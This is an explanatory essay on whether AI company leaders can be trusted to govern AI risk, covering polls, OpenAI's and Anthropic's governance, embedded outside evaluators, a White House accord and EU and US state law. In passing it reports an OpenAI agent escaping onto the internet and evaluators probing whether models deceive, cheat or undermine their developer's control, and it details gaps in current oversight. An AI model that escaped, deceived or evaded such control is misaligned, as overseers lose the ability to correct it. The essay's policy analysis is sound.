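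Many Americans know too little about the founders to judge their character. In the Tech Oversight Project's January poll, 44 per cent had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18 per cent for Zuckerberg. The accounts of Altman's dismissal and the testimony about his honesty could hardly have influenced that 44 per cent.

Party loyalty has a clearer effect. According to Axios (2026), which runs the reputation poll with Harris, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Between the two polls, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, and Altman and other technology leaders were seen to get on well with him.

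Trust varies even more between countries. Morning Consult found that the share of people who trust ChatGPT exceeded the share who don't by 73 percentage points in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Altman runs the company behind ChatGPT in all four countries, so a difference in leaders can't explain the gap. People in each country may hear different things about him, but it seems more likely that they differ in what they hope to get from AI and how they feel about technology companies generally.

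According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei wrote in August that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes going back decades. This explanation is convenient for him because it means the distrust isn't mainly about anything he did. It does fit the high level of distrust in 2023, before most Americans could have had an opinion of him. But it doesn't explain why voters in the Veleonis survey liked Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft but viewed all eight executives they were asked about negatively.

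The founders' conduct may still make some difference. Over the year to April 2026, trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4 points, while trust in OpenAI fell by 2.2, in Meta AI by 5 and in xAI by 5.5. Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon in February 2026 may have helped it, but the change was small and most people had no opinion of the company. To find out whether a founder's character affects trust, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after they learned something about him, such as what his colleagues said under oath.

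Amodei doubted that any publicity campaign would win the public over, and said "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. A cure would make people more grateful to Anthropic, but they would learn very little from it about whether Amodei would stop training a dangerous model.

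## Can those who warn of the danger be trusted to govern it?

If Amodei kept training a model when he ought to stop, someone else would have to stop him. The Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang raised the same problem with Altman in 2023, when she told him he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, according to Analytics India Magazine. Fast Company Middle East printed a fuller answer, in which he said that "no one person should be trusted here", that he had no shares with extra votes, and that it was important that the board could fire him. He also thought the board should eventually become democratic and include all of humanity.

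OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. At Davos in January, asked about his earlier remark, he said, "The board did that," as Fortune (2024) reported. His answer to Chang was good because it asked people to rely on someone else's power to remove him rather than on his character, but that power gives people little protection if the dismissal doesn't last.

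### How large a role?

AI company leaders have a real claim to a large role in governing AI. Their staff know the most about the models, including much that nobody has published. Their companies also control the systems directly. When an OpenAI agent got out onto the internet in September, no regulator in Washington or Brussels could have switched off the training run. Several leaders also worried about AI long before most politicians did. A government that shut them out would probably write worse rules and hear about accidents later.

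These are good reasons to make the leaders give evidence and to hold them responsible for running their systems safely, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decisions. Drug companies know more about their drugs than the US Food and Drug Administration does, and they run the trials, but the agency decides whether they can sell them. Early concern about AI is not much of a qualification either, since the people who founded OpenAI out of fear soon disagreed about which of them was safe to put in charge.

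The case against trusting AI company leaders to govern the danger is that they profit from going ahead while everyone else shares the risk, and that the public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, according to Fortune (2024). They wrote that "even with every advantage", self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice", as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reported. Losing a fight with Altman six months earlier may have made them readier to blame the company's structure, but as directors they had also seen it fail firsthand.

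Anyone proposing a check on these leaders should be able to explain who chooses the checker, what the checker can see and stop, and whether the company can undo the arrangement.

### OpenAI's board and foundation

OpenAI's board looked very powerful in 2023. Its directors answered to no shareholders, and the company's charter gave them a primary duty to humanity (Fortune, 2023). They fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about it a minute before the public did. Altman had wanted investors to have little power. Shin (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* that he expected to make decisions about superintelligence that stock market investors "would view very strangely". With investors kept weak, the board was the main check on him.

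But the board lacked adequate information. Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to PYMNTS. The board also couldn't enforce its decision to remove him, because most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Directors have much less power than their legal documents suggest if removing the chief executive would wreck the company.

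When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the business to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own standards. Few other checks on AI companies include this power. However, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. California is now suing both the Foundation and the business it is supposed to oversee, according to IBTimes UK.

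### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives a similar job to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to act through the directors they choose.

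In early October the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong. It could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, held three more, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, they would have won a vote that the trust was meant to control. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the fourth seat.

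The co-founders' majority of the votes lets them elect the remaining directors and decide most other shareholder business. The trust exists to make the board more independent, but its power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

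The trustees choose their own successors. Their agreement with Anthropic wasn't public when loops wrote, but loops presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If it does, the trust's survival may depend on whether the founders' special votes count towards that majority. Anthropic's staff could also do what OpenAI's did and threaten to leave if the trust's directors removed Amodei.

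### Leaders whom shareholders can't remove

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's founders with Zuckerberg and Musk, who control their own companies. The comparison is fair for ordinary shareholders, who can't outvote any of them. But Amodei has only one vote in seven when the founders decide how to use their special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the trust still elects most of the board. Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of Meta's votes by himself, so he can replace any director who tries to restrain him.

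Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which took it over in February 2026. xAI began as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. By May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had given up that status without announcing it. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

Hassabis is easier to remove than the others because Alphabet's chief executive could dismiss him, though Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, partly because DeepMind's founders didn't want one corporation to control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. More independence might have protected DeepMind from Google's commercial demands, but it would also have made Hassabis harder to overrule.

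### The embedded evaluators

Some of the evaluators whom Amodei promised in September are now at work. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can insist on removing narrowly defined information, but METR can dispute the removals in public.

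Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs the company's approval to publish its review.

METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than evaluators used to get. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Just before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open late in the talks, according to CNA.

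OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating. Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

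Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

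Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what such work requires, though he may resent his dismissal. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

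The most important restriction may be on what Transluce can publish. It can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. Recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first reason for slowing down, happens with internal models. The Foundation's safety committee will get the complete findings. Transluce did win the useful right to tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

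None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The companies also choose the evaluators. OpenAI could end its programme by letting the pilots expire, although it and Transluce plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

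### The White House accord

OpenAI linked its programme to a weaker promise than Altman's. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

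In its November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well be keeping the promise it made at the White House while falling short of the one Altman made 17 days earlier. A vague agreement can do harm by giving companies an easier standard to meet. But the accord does cover Meta and xAI, whose leaders had not pledged to take in evaluators.

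### What the law can do

A company can't rewrite a law the way it rewrites its own safety framework. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in October, 3 per cent would be about $2.4 billion. However, the law mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, and it is much less clear what the Commission could do about a dangerous model that a company uses only inside its San Francisco offices.

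American states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It protects employees who report such risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its safety framework, but must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315.

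The California and New York laws mostly require companies to disclose information. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Congress could also override state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with his policy.

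If it succeeds, California's lawsuit against OpenAI could do more than a disclosure law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding orders to end the alleged practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from them. The civil penalties could be trivial by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the company and one by the Foundation, the two would owe $400,000 in total, though the court might count violations differently. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and it comes after the damage has happened.

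| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can see | What the checker can stop | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's directors | What OpenAI and its evaluators show it | The release of a model | Perhaps, if staff and investors revolt |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | What its directors learn | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | Perhaps, through a large majority of shareholders |
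| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | About as much as the company's risk assessors | Nothing | Yes |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing | Yes |
| White House accord | Each company | What it agrees with its auditor | Nothing | Yes |
| European Commission | EU governments and parliament | Documents and models it demands | Sales of a model in the EU | No, except by leaving the EU |
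| California's attorney general | California's voters | Company reports and what he can subpoena | Whatever a court agrees to stop | No, though Congress might |

METR has the most access but can't stop anything, while the Commission can take a model off the market but has much less access. A law could combine access with enforcement by letting a public body choose the evaluators and halt training based on what they find. Amodei has proposed compulsory evaluators, so part of the argument is now about who would choose them and what would happen after a bad report.

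### Three earlier cases of insiders who asked for rules

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents didn't happen, and the agency later relaxed the rules.

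Asilomar is the best precedent for trusting insiders, because the biologists stopped their own experiments before anyone had been hurt and before they asked others to act. But they mostly worked at universities and had little money at stake. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. Many of them also depended on government grants, so the government could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. That wouldn't work on a company that can raise $81 billion from investors. Even at the time, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

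In March 2019, Zuckerberg called in the Washington Post for regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data between services. Congress passed no general privacy law. In January 2025, with Trump about to return to office, Zuckerberg complained that Europe's growing number of laws was institutionalising censorship. An executive can call for regulation for years without getting much of it, then turn against it when the politics change. But the parallel with AI is weak on motive. Zuckerberg wrote a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He was responding to harm his company had already done, whereas Altman and Musk warned about AI before OpenAI existed.

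The least flattering comparison is with Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He testified to Congress, backed a bill that would have put much of the industry under one federal regulator, and published proposed industry standards in October 2022. FTX collapsed the next month, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. He then told a Vox reporter that his talk of regulation had been mostly public relations, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. (FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.)

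No one has shown that an AI company leader was hiding anything similar, and Bankman-Fried promoted his product as safe, whereas Amodei and Altman warn about theirs. The comparison is still useful because two auditing firms, both hired by FTX, had approved its accounts for 2021. The presence of an outside assessor is therefore not reassuring unless we know who picked the assessor and which records the assessor could get.

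### Do good checks make character irrelevant?

Altman's honesty matters because outsiders have limited power to see what an AI company does and to stop it, and someone inside the company decides much of what they see. For example, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

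The public statement may have been literally true, and Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. But a reader would have taken the statement to mean a figure well below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this because Anthropic's managers, who had chosen the reassuring wording, also chose to let METR check it against the private version.

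METR's work still leaves the public relying on Anthropic to some extent. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. This helps readers see what is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

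Better access for inspectors can reduce the dependence on one person's honesty. According to California, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it reported to the state. An inspector who picked three of 80 at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one the public didn't know about, while an inspector shown only the cases OpenAI had published would have found none. But OpenAI also compiled the full list, so an independent inspector would need to see the raw logs and talk to the engineers alone.

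METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for a leader to control what evaluators hear, but employees would still have to be willing to talk. OpenAI fired three of its safety staff in the autumn, and whatever its reasons, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

Most of the checks inside these companies are voluntary, so a leader's character also affects whether they exist. Amodei chose to invite evaluators in, and Altman has so far given them less access than he promised. If a law made the checks compulsory, a leader's willingness would matter less. But his staff would still be the first to know when a model did something alarming, and whether they recorded it would depend partly on how he had treated the last person who brought him bad news.
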